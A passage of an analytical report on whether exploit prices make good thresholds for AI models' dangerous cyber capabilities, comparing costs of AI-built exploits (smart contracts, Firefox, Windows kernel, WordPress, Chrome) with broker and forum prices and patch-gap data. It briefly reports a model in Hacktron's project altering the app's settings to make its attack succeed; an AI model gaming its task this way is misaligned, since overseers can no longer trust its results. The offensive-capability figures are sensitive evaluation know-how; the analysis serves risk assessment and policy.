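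In a second experiment, in October 2025, GPT-5 tried once to exploit each of 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known flaws. The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract. GPT-5 found two zero-days worth $3,694 in simulated theft, an average profit of $109 per zero-day after costs. Sonnet 4.5 found the same two.

This is the most useful dollar figure in any of these tests because it accounts for failures and compares the attacker's spending with the proceeds. It also suggests a threshold that doesn't depend on an arbitrary sum. A model becomes more worrying when searching at random starts to pay for itself, because an attacker can then use the proceeds to expand the search.

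In practice, a break-even threshold would be unreliable. GPT-5 made a total profit of $218, but one of its two exploits was worth about $2,500, so without it the model would have lost more than $2,000. The same exploit would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to steal. The calculation also leaves out wages and changes whenever a developer changes its prices. Because break-even doesn't distinguish a small profit from a catastrophe, a developer that had used it as its critical threshold would have had to stop work on GPT-5 over the $218 profit.

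## Does a high price mean an exploit is hard to make?

The dollar scores in those tests often depended more on how much money a smart contract held, or how a bounty programme set its rates, than on how hard the hacking was. Broker prices look more promising, because brokers pay the most for work that very few people can do. A developer could use these prices to measure a model's ability if harder exploits sold for more, and still did once AI could do some of the work.

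### Price and production cost

Pesoli and colleagues list five factors that determine price, including usefulness and scarcity, but production cost is not one of them. In their model, production cost affects price only indirectly, because few people will make an exploit that is expensive to produce, which keeps it scarce. The model also doesn't specify how the factors combine, so nobody can calculate a price from it.

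Suppose two exploits each take $200,000 of work. One breaks into a current iPhone, and the other into a phone that almost nobody uses any more. The first might sell for $2 million, while the second might not sell at all. *What Is a Bug Worth?* defines an exploit's value as the payoff a particular buyer expects from it, minus the costs of finding the flaw, building the exploit chain and keeping it working. By that definition, difficulty makes an exploit less valuable to whoever bears those costs. Difficulty raises the price only by reducing competition from other sellers.

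For production cost, Pesoli and colleagues do give a usable formula. An AI model generates reports of possible flaws, and someone has to check them. The cost per validated finding is:

*(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real vulnerabilities)*

Pesoli and colleagues apply it to a search of Firefox by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The model's 112 reports led to 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, accepted (19.6 percent). Anthropic didn't say what the search cost, so they assume $5,000 to $20,000. They also assume that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour spends half an hour to two hours on each report, which adds $5,600 to $56,000. On these assumptions, a validated finding costs about $480 to $3,450, and checking the reports can easily cost more than running the model.

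*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that all 112 reports described real bugs. The other 90 were therefore presumably minor, or parts of the same vulnerabilities. Someone looking for exploits to sell would still have to discard most of the reports.

### Why the $50 figure misleads

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also describe running Mythos a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of less than $20,000. The model discovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that discovered the flaw cost under $50.

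The expected cost of finding such a flaw is the cost of one run divided by the chance that a run finds it. An average run cost about $20, so if one run in a thousand finds the flaw, the expected cost is $20 ÷ 0.001, or $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn against putting the cost at $50, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, spending another $20,000 on a thousand runs would give only a 63 percent chance of success. A searcher who wanted to be 95 percent sure would need about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. The one in 1,000 figure is a rough guess based on one success. The expected cost would be $6,000 if the true chance were one in 300, and $100,000 if it were one in 5,000.

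The cost per finding is much lower for a searcher who would accept any of the findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 per finding. But the 27-year-old flaw was the most critical one Mythos found in OpenBSD, and it only crashes the machine. Mythos therefore apparently found no way to take over an OpenBSD machine for the $20,000, and the cost of an exploit that could do so remains unknown.

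Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox vulnerabilities it had found and asked it to turn each one into an exploit. According to Anthropic, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. That is about $2,000 per exploit. Both exploits worked only in a test environment with some security features removed, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped them.

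The $2,000 also leaves out the cost of finding the flaws. With the search and checking costs that Pesoli and colleagues assume, the two exploits cost between $14,600 and $80,000 in total, or $7,300 to $40,000 each.

Failed attempts add much less to the cost of an exploit when a model usually succeeds. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* gives the success rate as 72.4 percent, which would mean 250 attempts. If each attempt had cost $50, the expected cost of an exploit would have been $69. The cost of one successful run is therefore a fairly accurate estimate of the cost of an exploit only when the model usually succeeds.

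### What Hacktron got for $6,283

Hacktron, a security company, built a more complete exploit with Opus 4.6. Over a week, one of its researchers directed the model against the copy of Chrome inside Discord, a chat app. That copy was nine major versions out of date. The model tried 27 approaches that failed, and the researcher spent about 20 hours getting it out of dead ends. At one point the model changed the app's settings to make the attack easy, so someone also had to check that its successes were real. The computing cost $2,283, and Hacktron valued the researcher's time at about $4,000, nearly two-thirds of the $6,283 total.

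Hacktron considers this profitable, but its figures don't clearly show that. It mentions a Google programme that pays $10,000 for an exploit in Chrome's V8 engine, but only if it works on the latest version. Discord had paid the company $5,000 for its last submission, which wouldn't have covered the cost. Strangers on Twitter had offered $50,000. If they were serious, the price of similar work could vary tenfold depending on the buyer.

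### Why these costs can't be compared with a $3 million chain

Much of the confusion about prices comes from treating different products as one, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?*. A flaw, a limited power that the flaw gives an attacker, a full exploit chain and lasting access to a target all have different prices. Crowdfense's 2024 offer of up to $3 million for Chrome was for working, exclusive capability, and none of these three projects produced that:

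| Project | Cost | What it produced | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD search | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings, the most critical of which crashes the machine | Control of the machine |
| Firefox exploits | About $4,000 | Two crude exploits for flaws already found | A normal version of Firefox and a sandbox escape |
| Hacktron's exploit | $6,283 | A working exploit for an old version of Chrome, using flaws that were already public | Unknown flaws, a current version and a sandbox escape |

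XBOW's chain comes closer because it used unknown flaws to escape the sandbox of a current version of Chrome. Crowdfense's maximum price was 75 times the $40,000 XBOW spent on the model, but XBOW did not need to keep its chain secret or maintain it.

### The $25 WordPress exploit

WordPress, the software behind about a third of all websites, offers the best comparison between an exploit's price and its production cost. In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over a WordPress site without an account. In about ten hours, the model produced a complete exploit chain that worked against an ordinary installation. It used half of one week's allowance on a $200 monthly subscription, or about $25. Kues then spent a day working out what the model had done and writing a report. According to Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers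 pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), brokers pay $500,000 for such an exploit, about 20,000 times what the model's work cost.

This comparison has some of the same problems as the others. The $500,000 is probably a list price. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) reports that in May a seller on a criminal forum asked $105,000 for an exploit said to do the same thing, but nobody has confirmed that the exploit existed. The $25 is a share of a flat subscription fee, which may not cover the cost of the computing. It also comes from a successful search, and people rarely publish articles about searches that find nothing. But even if it took a hundred such searches to get one exploit, the model would cost $2,500, far less than either price.

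The high price is easy to explain without a high production cost, because the exploit was both scarce and useful. This was the first flaw of its kind in WordPress's core software for almost a decade, according to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), and it affected hundreds of millions of sites. The scarcity probably reflected how hard the work was for people. Kues is certain that no researcher could have found and completed the chain in ten hours without AI. The $500,000 price was therefore a reasonable sign of how hard the exploit was for human researchers to make, but a very poor sign of how hard it was for Sol.

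### How the same ability can fall below a dollar threshold

The price may not stay at $500,000 if many people can use a model like Sol. Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the security firm Margin Research, has studied the exploit trade. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) describes a new kind of product: an exploit that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, but in a program that AI models are searching heavily. The buyer has to assume that someone else will soon find the flaw, and may also discover that a rival already owns the same exploit.

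A shorter expected life lowers an exploit's price even if the exploit is just as good. Suppose a government values secret access to a certain phone at $100,000 a month. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that the flaw gets fixed, the exploit will last 20 months on average, and the government should pay up to $2 million. Now suppose that many researchers get models that can find the flaw, and the monthly chance rises to 25 percent. The average life drops to four months and the maximum price to $400,000. A developer with a $1 million threshold would class a model that can make this exploit as dangerous before the change but not after it, even though the phone, the exploit and the model's skill are the same.

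The government would also need five times as many exploits to keep the same access, so it would want the model's help more than before. Competition could push the price down further. If ten teams can each make such an exploit for $60,000, a seller will struggle to get $400,000.

A falling price can be a useful signal, because a new model adds less danger if attackers can already buy the same exploits cheaply. OpenAI's requirement that a danger be "net new" follows similar reasoning. But the developer may have caused the fall. If it released a model that made million-dollar exploits easy to produce, the price would drop, and its next model could pass the same test without stronger safeguards. Several developers could also lower the price for one another this way, even if each followed its own policy.

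### How better defences can push a model over the threshold

Suppose a model can make an exploit chain for a certain browser at an expected cost of $5,000. The chain sells for $800,000, which puts the model below a capability threshold set at $1 million. The browser's maker then blocks three-quarters of the ways in. Human experts fail more often, and the price doubles to $1.6 million, which is above the threshold. The model can still find a way in, but it needs four times as many attempts, which raises the expected cost to $20,000 per chain.

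The model now counts as dangerous, even though it hasn't changed and attackers who use it are worse off. The old browser may have been too easy to show how capable the model was. That would be a good reason to test models on harder targets, but the developer could have chosen one without looking at the price.

Changes in what buyers want, or in how a broker advertises, can also move a model across the threshold. If a developer had set a $5 million threshold based on Operation Zero's prices, a model that could build a phone exploit chain would have counted as dangerous in 2023 but not in 2025, after the broker reportedly cut its price.

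Even if prices rise steadily, a fixed price threshold will gradually cover less impressive work. At 44 percent a year, the rate at which published offers used to rise, an exploit that sells for $250,000 now would sell for more than $1 million in four years. Some of that increase may reflect better defences, but a developer can't tell how much from the price alone.

### Which way are prices going?

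Many people in the security industry expect AI to make exploits cheap in general, and the supply of flaws is growing. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) recounts how, in November, a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered could let an attacker run code remotely. The underlying study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

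These figures count disclosed flaws, which lose most of their value to a broker once the software's maker knows about them. They show that more people can find flaws, but not that reliable, secret exploit chains have become common.

Pesoli and colleagues instead expect the market to split, with weak reports becoming cheap, well-documented findings that help software makers selling at a premium, and finished exploit chains remaining a separate, expensive product. AISLE predicts something similar for a different reason. When everyone uses the same few public models to look for flaws, they tend to find the same ones, so those findings are never exclusive and flaws that only one party can find become more valuable.

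The latest broker prices that AISLE cites as evidence match Crowdfense's 2024 offers, so we can't learn much from them about the effect of the models released since then. The WordPress case also doesn't fully fit AISLE's argument. Kues used a public model and adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published, yet a broker would apparently still have paid a lot for the result.

D'Antoine thinks the market could swing quickly between too many exploits and too few, depending on the target and on which models are available, rather than move steadily in either direction. If so, one month's price could be a poor guide to the next month's, and a developer that updated its threshold once a year could easily do so at an unusual moment.

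Almost no recent price data is available to compare with these forecasts. In 2026 Crowdfense was still offering up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and $5 million for an Android one, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Those were also its top prices in 2024. No new broker price list or documented sale from late 2026 appears to be public.

Crowdfense's unchanged price list is weak evidence against a general collapse in prices. But if offers had continued to rise by 44 percent a year, a $7 million offer would have grown to about $14.5 million in two years. Perhaps AI has held prices down while better defences pushed them up, or perhaps Crowdfense hasn't updated its list. The split forecast seems somewhat more plausible than a general fall, because buyers still need reliability and secrecy, but there is little evidence for it.

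A split wouldn't make a dollar threshold stable anyway. AISLE expects each new model to make some difficult discoveries easy, and even harder ones to replace them at the top of the market. A high price would then show only that most people couldn't yet make the exploit with the models available at the time. The first model able to make it would exceed the threshold, but later models with the same ability might not.

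### Freezing prices, fixing the targets or measuring cost

One remedy is to use prices from before capable AI. A developer could take Crowdfense's 2024 list and value a Chrome chain at $3 million permanently, even if chains later sold for $100,000. This would keep the valuation stable, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the list.

The developer would also have to decide which version of Chrome to test. If it used the 2024 version, a model could look up flaws that have since become public, as Hacktron's did with Discord's old copy. If it used the current version, the $3 million would be the price of breaking a different version. The developer would then be testing whether a model can break current Chrome, and the price would play no part in that test.

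A second remedy is for the developer to use prices only once, to choose a basket of important targets, and then count how many a model can break. Statisticians similarly measure inflation by tracking the cost of a fixed list of goods. A later fall in exploit prices would not change the threshold. For example, the basket could be the six targets for which Crowdfense offered more than $1 million, and a model might count as dangerous if it could break any three in their current official versions.

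Better defences would still affect the result. If two of the six products became much more secure, a model that used to break three might now break only one. The lower count is reasonable if the developer wants to measure danger to people with updated devices, but it is misleading as a measure of skill and leaves out the danger to everyone who hasn't updated.

Developers also need to replace obsolete targets in the basket. Hacking Team, for example, bought exploits for Flash, which Adobe has since discontinued. Developers can test the same models on the old and new targets to see whether the replacement is harder. If several models break the old target and none can break the new one, keeping the requirement at three out of six would make the threshold harder to reach.

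The third remedy is to use production cost instead of price. A developer could define the threshold as the ability to produce a working exploit chain for current Chrome at an expected cost below $50,000, including labour and failed attempts. The developer could measure this in its own laboratory without knowing anything about brokers.

Whether the cost of XBOW's chain falls above or below the threshold could depend on how many people worked on it, which is unclear. At XBOW's own rate of $15,000 per person per month, six days of work by one researcher would bring the total to about $43,000, below the threshold, while four researchers would bring it to about $52,000, above it.

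Production costs also change quickly. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test in which AI models searched for a known critical flaw in V8. A run with an older model took 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A model available in July 2026 found it for $43, and one available in September found it for about $4. Xint sells security testing, and an attacker would probably spend more because Xint's researchers already knew the flaw was there. Even so, the cost in the test fell about tenfold in two months. The ability is also spreading to models that anyone can download. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports that one of these models built exploits for patched flaws at a median cost of $25.42.

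Unlike a fall in exploit prices, a fall in production cost moves a model toward the threshold, which is usually right because the attacker's work has become cheaper. But the developer sets the price of using its own model, so it could make a $40,000 exploit chain cost $60,000 by charging 50 percent more. The developer could prevent this by calculating costs at a standard price for computing.

Outsiders would also need enough detail to check the result. Pesoli and colleagues recommend that companies publish the number of runs, the cost of failed ones, the hours people spent checking and the engineering done beforehand. With those figures, outside experts could recalculate the cost using different wages or computing prices. They would still need to know which attackers the threshold was meant to stop, because $50,000 is trivial for a government but a lot for a small criminal group.

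## Exploits for flaws that already have a patch

A small criminal group can use an n-day exploit against people who haven't installed the patch, so it may not need to spend $50,000 or find an unknown flaw. N-day exploits usually sell for much less than zero-days, so a developer that measured danger by price would give them little weight. But attackers use them heavily, and AI models have become very good at making them.

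### Why n-day exploits sell for less

In Pesoli and colleagues' model, buyers pay more for an exploit that is scarce, exclusive and hard to replace. An n-day exploit is usually none of these. Anyone can study the patch, so a seller can't promise that a rival won't soon have the same exploit, and a buyer who dislikes the price can build their own.

N-day exploits also tend to expire sooner. A government that would pay $2 million for 20 months of access to a phone should pay at most about $50,000 for an n-day exploit if the phone will install the patch in two weeks, even though the exploit gives the same access while it works.

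Exploits for patched flaws sell for less partly because the patch lets the attacker skip most of the search for the flaw. But the attacker still has to turn the flaw into control of the machine, which can be as hard as it is with a zero-day.

### What Google and criminals pay

Google buys both zero-day and n-day exploits for the Linux kernel, and in two of its programmes a zero-day earned less than twice as much as a comparable n-day. In the first, announced in November 2021, Google (2021) offered $31,337 for exploiting a flaw that already had a public patch, and up to $50,337 for exploiting an unpatched flaw or using a new technique. Under an early version of the rules for kernelCTF, a later programme, Google paid a base reward of $21,337 for either kind of exploit. Bonuses for reliability and for working on a more restricted system could raise that to $51,337, and a zero-day earned another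 $20,000.

Google started a similar programme for Chrome's V8 engine, called v8CTF, in October 2023. It paid $10,000 for a valid exploit whether or not the flaw was already known, according to SecurityWeek. Researchers who had found the flaw themselves could also collect the ordinary Chrome bounty.

Google (2023) said it wanted to learn how people exploit its software and to test new defences against real exploits. An n-day exploit is nearly as useful for that as a zero-day. Google doesn't need secrecy, because it isn't trying to get into anyone's computer. Its rewards are therefore probably a better guide than a broker's offers to how much skill it takes to build an exploit, although Google still chooses the amounts and often pays only the first person to submit.

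On criminal forums the difference can be much larger. *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk*, a study by Fuentes and Lee for the security company Trend Micro, covers listings from January 2023 to January 2026. One seller asked $10,000 for a Windows n-day exploit and $150,000 for a Windows zero-day, 15 times as much. At the cheap end, someone offered an exploit for FortiWeb, which protects websites, for $2,000.

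These are asking prices, and the only way to confirm that an exploit works is to buy it. Sellers also mislabel exploits. Positive Technologies found a seller asking $200,000 for a "zero-day" in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, but the advertisement cited flaws patched in 2021. Fuentes and Lee put the range of prices at $500 to $115,000 per copy, but their own table lists exploits for VMware's ESXi server software at over $1 million.

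Prices usually fall after a patch. Fuentes and Ding give several examples from 2018 to 2020 in *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*. One kernel exploit dropped from $10,000 to $5,000 in about two months. An exploit for Zyxel storage devices started at $20,000 as a zero-day, and another seller offered it for $10,000 after the patch. Six months after the first advertisement, a buyer was offering up to $2,000. Fuentes and Ding describe this as a fall from $20,000 to $2,000, but that compares a seller's asking price with a buyer's offer, so the real fall may have been smaller.

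Attackers may still want an exploit that sells for a low price. In Fuentes and Lee's study, about 70 percent of the exploits that forum users requested were for vulnerabilities more than two years old. A seller can also sell the same n-day exploit to many people, in which case the price of one copy understates the seller's income and the number of attackers who have the exploit.

### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

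*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reported how well Anthropic's models could turn patches into exploits. The researchers switched off the safeguards on the company's public models for the test.

The first part used 18 security patches for the engine that runs web code in Firefox. For each patch, a model received the changed source code, the name of the affected component, the flaw's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The model had no internet access. The researchers also removed the test that Firefox's developers wrote to check the fix, because it could have revealed how to trigger the flaw. Each model had three attempts at each patch.

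The models first had to write a proof of concept that crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, did this for 14 of the 18 patches. It finished the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. The models then tried to turn the crashes into exploits that could read a secret file outside the engine's reach. Mythos built eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

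The second part used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had patched in January and February. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the finished program, a rough machine-made reconstruction of its code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. They tested their work on a live copy of Windows Server 2025, starting from an ordinary user account. Mythos crashed the system through 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It then built eight exploits that gave the ordinary account full control of the machine, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

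| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine: crash through the patched flaw | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox engine: working exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows kernel: crash through the patched flaw | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows kernel: full control | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Opus 4.8 was close to Mythos at causing crashes but far behind at building exploits. Older models did even worse, with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 building one Firefox exploit each and the others building none. Mythos was also more consistent. With 50 attempts at each Firefox crash, it succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one.

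The results also raise doubts about the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which patches are urgent. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos produced a proof of concept for 13 of them. It gained full control using one flaw rated unlikely to be exploited. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect what human researchers find difficult.

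None of these exploits was a complete attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, so they didn't have to get past the full browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits worked only for someone who could already run programs on the machine. A real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

The reported times are optimistic too. They are based on the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and on an attacker working on all of them at once. The researchers also spent about two hours preparing the Windows reconstructions beforehand. The fees exclude the work of building and checking the test.

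Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator without special expertise can now turn a month of patches into exploits in one afternoon for a few thousand dollars. This goes somewhat beyond their results, because Mythos failed to take control through 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, it needed about 12 hours for the Firefox exploits, and experts had set up the whole process. But n-day exploits would still be quick and cheap to make if they took several times as much time and money.

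Hacktron later compared models on a known V8 flaw. Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 completed the exploit, and two models with downloadable weights, Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2, completed most of it. Hacktron's researcher guessed that the downloadable models, which anyone can run without the developers' safeguards, were about four months behind.

### How long the patch gap lasts

For the Firefox flaws, the updated browser came out a median of 19 days after the fix appeared in Mozilla's public source code. During that time, attackers could read the fix but users couldn't install it. Mythos would have had its first exploit 18 days before the updated browser came out.

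For Windows, the researchers used the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a service that installs Microsoft's updates on an organisation's computers. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of those computers and forces a restart on day 11. Mythos's slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

Attackers used to need much longer. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 n-day vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. A two-week patch gap, fairly safe when an exploit took a month to build, is dangerous when attackers can build one in an afternoon.

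Firefox and Autopatch are also among the faster cases. Slack and Teams, like Discord, contain their own copies of Chrome's code, which often lag weeks or months behind the browser, according to Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*. A user with a fully updated Chrome can therefore still be running an old copy of the same code in a chat app.

### What attackers exploit

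VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, records when evidence first appears that someone has used a vulnerability in a real attack. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 such vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, compared with 884 in all of 2025. The table groups them by how long after their publication the evidence appeared.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
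|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

For about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities in 2026, the first evidence of exploitation came after publication, and for 61 percent it came more than a month after. Some attackers will have started before anyone noticed, so the true share of zero-days could be higher than 23 percent. But the table counts each vulnerability only once, when that evidence first appears, so it leaves out continuing attacks through flaws that criminals have used for years. It also doesn't show how many victims each flaw had.

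Attackers may be getting faster. In six months, 75 vulnerabilities were first exploited in the month after publication, almost as many as the 80 in all of 2025. The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. We would expect this if AI were helping attackers build n-day exploits, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share exploited on or before publication rose from 23.6 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025. It then fell back to 23 percent.

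VulnCheck describes AI's effect so far as "real but modest". It found that attackers had exploited about 200 of the vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, much like in 2024 and 2025, even though far more vulnerabilities were being published. Attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. These figures end in June, and exploitation is often discovered long after a vulnerability is published, so they probably understate the effect of the newest models.

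On November 8, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free medical records software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. It also set up vulnerable copies as bait. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the bait machines recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, and some attackers stole database passwords. OpenEMR is not among the six products for which the broker Crowdfense offered more than $1 million.

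### One zero-day or a month of n-days?

Suppose an attacker wants to take over as many as possible of an organisation's 10,000 Windows computers, and already has an ordinary account on each one, as Mythos's Windows exploits require. The attacker could pay the forum seller $150,000 for a zero-day. Suppose also that the price includes exclusive use and that the exploit works on every machine.

The other option is to build n-day exploits with a model like Mythos. Eight exploits from two months of patches is about four a month, which would cost $8,000 a month at $2,000 each. Suppose 10 percent of the machines lack each patch, the share that Autopatch typically hasn't reached after a week.

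The number of machines the attacker can take over depends on whether the same ones are always patched late. If they are, all four exploits work on the same 1,000 machines. If each patch instead misses an independently random tenth of the machines, about 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴) are open to at least one exploit.

| | Attacker's spending | Machines exposed | Cost per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zero-day | $150,000 | 10,000 | $15 |
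| Four n-days, same machines always lag | $8,000 | 1,000 | $8 |
| Four n-days, different machines lag | $8,000 | about 3,440 | $2.33 |

The n-days are cheaper per machine in both cases. If the same machines always lag, the n-days stay cheaper as long as more than about 5 percent of the organisation's computers are unpatched. This cost advantage depends on the attacker having a capable model. An attacker who instead bought four n-day exploits from the forum seller at $10,000 each would pay $40 per machine if the same 1,000 always lagged, which is more than the zero-day would cost.

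Even 1,000 machines are more than enough for a criminal who needs only a few to steal data or demand a ransom. But if a spy wants the chief executive's computer and it is up to date, none of the n-days will work, and the zero-day could be worth the whole $150,000. Buyers who pay brokers millions for a phone exploit are often in the spy's position, so their prices are a poor guide to what an attacker could do to a large number of badly maintained machines.

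A capability threshold set at exploits worth $1 million would miss this danger. At the forum seller's n-day price, Mythos's eight Windows exploits would be worth $10,000 each, or $80,000 together. Adding up prices wouldn't help much, because a model would need 100 such exploits to match one $1 million zero-day.

Price also doesn't measure how soon after a patch an exploit is ready, which determines how many machines are still exposed. An exploit ready six hours after a patch can reach almost every computer, while the same exploit six weeks later might reach only a few. A buyer might pay more for the early one, but no published price list shows how much more.

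### Can defenders close the gap?

A defender of price anchors could reply that the higher price of zero-days is justified. An organisation can respond to faster n-day exploits by patching faster, but a zero-day has no patch to install. If the organisation in the example reduced its unpatched share to 1 percent, and the same machines were unpatched each time, the four n-days would expose only 100 machines, at $80 per machine. The zero-day would still expose all 10,000, at $15 per machine.

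Some defenders are already speeding up patching. Mozilla now releases its smaller Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now recommends patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

Criminals use zero-days too. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4 percent of the vulnerabilities linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered because someone was exploiting them as zero-days. This is strong evidence that zero-days are not a concern only for governments and their targets. Most victims may still have been attacked after a patch existed, because criminals can keep using a flaw long after its discovery.

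The reply holds for well-run organisations with modern software, and a threshold meant to protect them could reasonably give zero-days extra weight. But the 15-fold difference on the forum is a poor guide to how much extra weight to give, since Google's kernel rewards differed by less than a factor of two.

Many other organisations can't patch quickly. They may have to test an update first in case it crashes their systems, or wait until they can shut a machine down without disrupting their work. Medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance periods or depend on a manufacturer for updates. In February 2026, Fuentes and Lee found more than 270,000 systems still exposed to SMBGhost, a critical six-year-old Windows flaw. A cheap n-day exploit can work as well as an expensive zero-day against machines like these, which include the kind of industrial systems that OpenAI's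 thresholds are partly meant to protect.

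## What buyers gain and what victims lose

An old, unpatched hospital machine is cheap to attack, but an attack on it could do great harm. Cases like this count against the fourth claim behind a price anchor, that an exploit's price tracks both what attackers gain from it and the harm that follows. Buyers have no reason to pay for damage that doesn't benefit them, and they won't pay their full expected gain if they can get the same result for less. Pesoli and colleagues list some alternatives to a new exploit: known vulnerabilities, stolen passwords, exposed equipment, deceived staff, insiders and compromised suppliers.

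### What states pay to read a phone

A government that wants to read someone's phone secretly and remotely has few of these alternatives. Many governments buy spyware, which combines exploits with software for collecting messages, calls and location. In 2016 NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware, charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, according to a leaked price list in *Confirmed Historical Prices*. Including installation, those ten phones cost $115,000 each. Another 100 phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each, presumably because NSO could use the same exploits on all of them.

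Whole contracts run to tens of millions of dollars:

| Customer or offer | Spyware | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican federal agencies, 31 contracts, 2011–2018 | Pegasus | $61 million |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Pegasus | $55 million |
| Ghana, 2015 | Pegasus | $8 million |
| Leaked offer, unlimited infections, ten phones monitored at once | Predator | €16 million |

The Mexican government disclosed its total, while the Saudi figure comes from press reports that cite anonymous sources. Ghana paid its $8 million to a reseller, which passed $5.5 million to NSO.

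Each of these sums covers more than an exploit. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, argue that the exploits in such a product are probably worth around $10 million, because the vendor can sell the same ones to many governments. They acknowledge that nobody outside the trade knows how much of a contract pays for the exploits rather than the rest of the spyware.

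A government pays far less when it already holds the phone. In 2018, the forensics company Cellebrite charged American police $1,500 to unlock a phone they sent in. Two years earlier, the FBI had paid $900,000 to get into the San Bernardino iPhone. The phones and their software differed, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a buyer's willingness to pay can fall quickly once a cheaper method exists.

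### What a ransomware group would pay

Ransomware groups encrypt an organisation's files, often steal copies, and demand money. They can use almost any way into almost any company. Two large collections of breach data show how intruders got in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers its own investigations in 2025.

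| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: by email only) | 16% | 6% |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Deceiving staff with a false story, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Access gained earlier by another group | not listed | 10% |

Exploits rank first in both, although the categories don't match exactly. The figures count break-ins rather than spending, and an attacker can use one cheap n-day exploit hundreds of times, so the ranking doesn't mean that criminals pay a lot for exploits.

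Exploits also matter less in some of the cases most relevant to criminals. Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant, reports that ransomware attackers most often got in through access that another group had already gained, at 30 percent, double its share in 2024. In attacks on cloud services, exploits accounted for 6 percent and voice phishing for 23 percent, according to SecurityWeek. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found that exploited vulnerabilities were no longer the most common root cause, as they had been for the previous three years.

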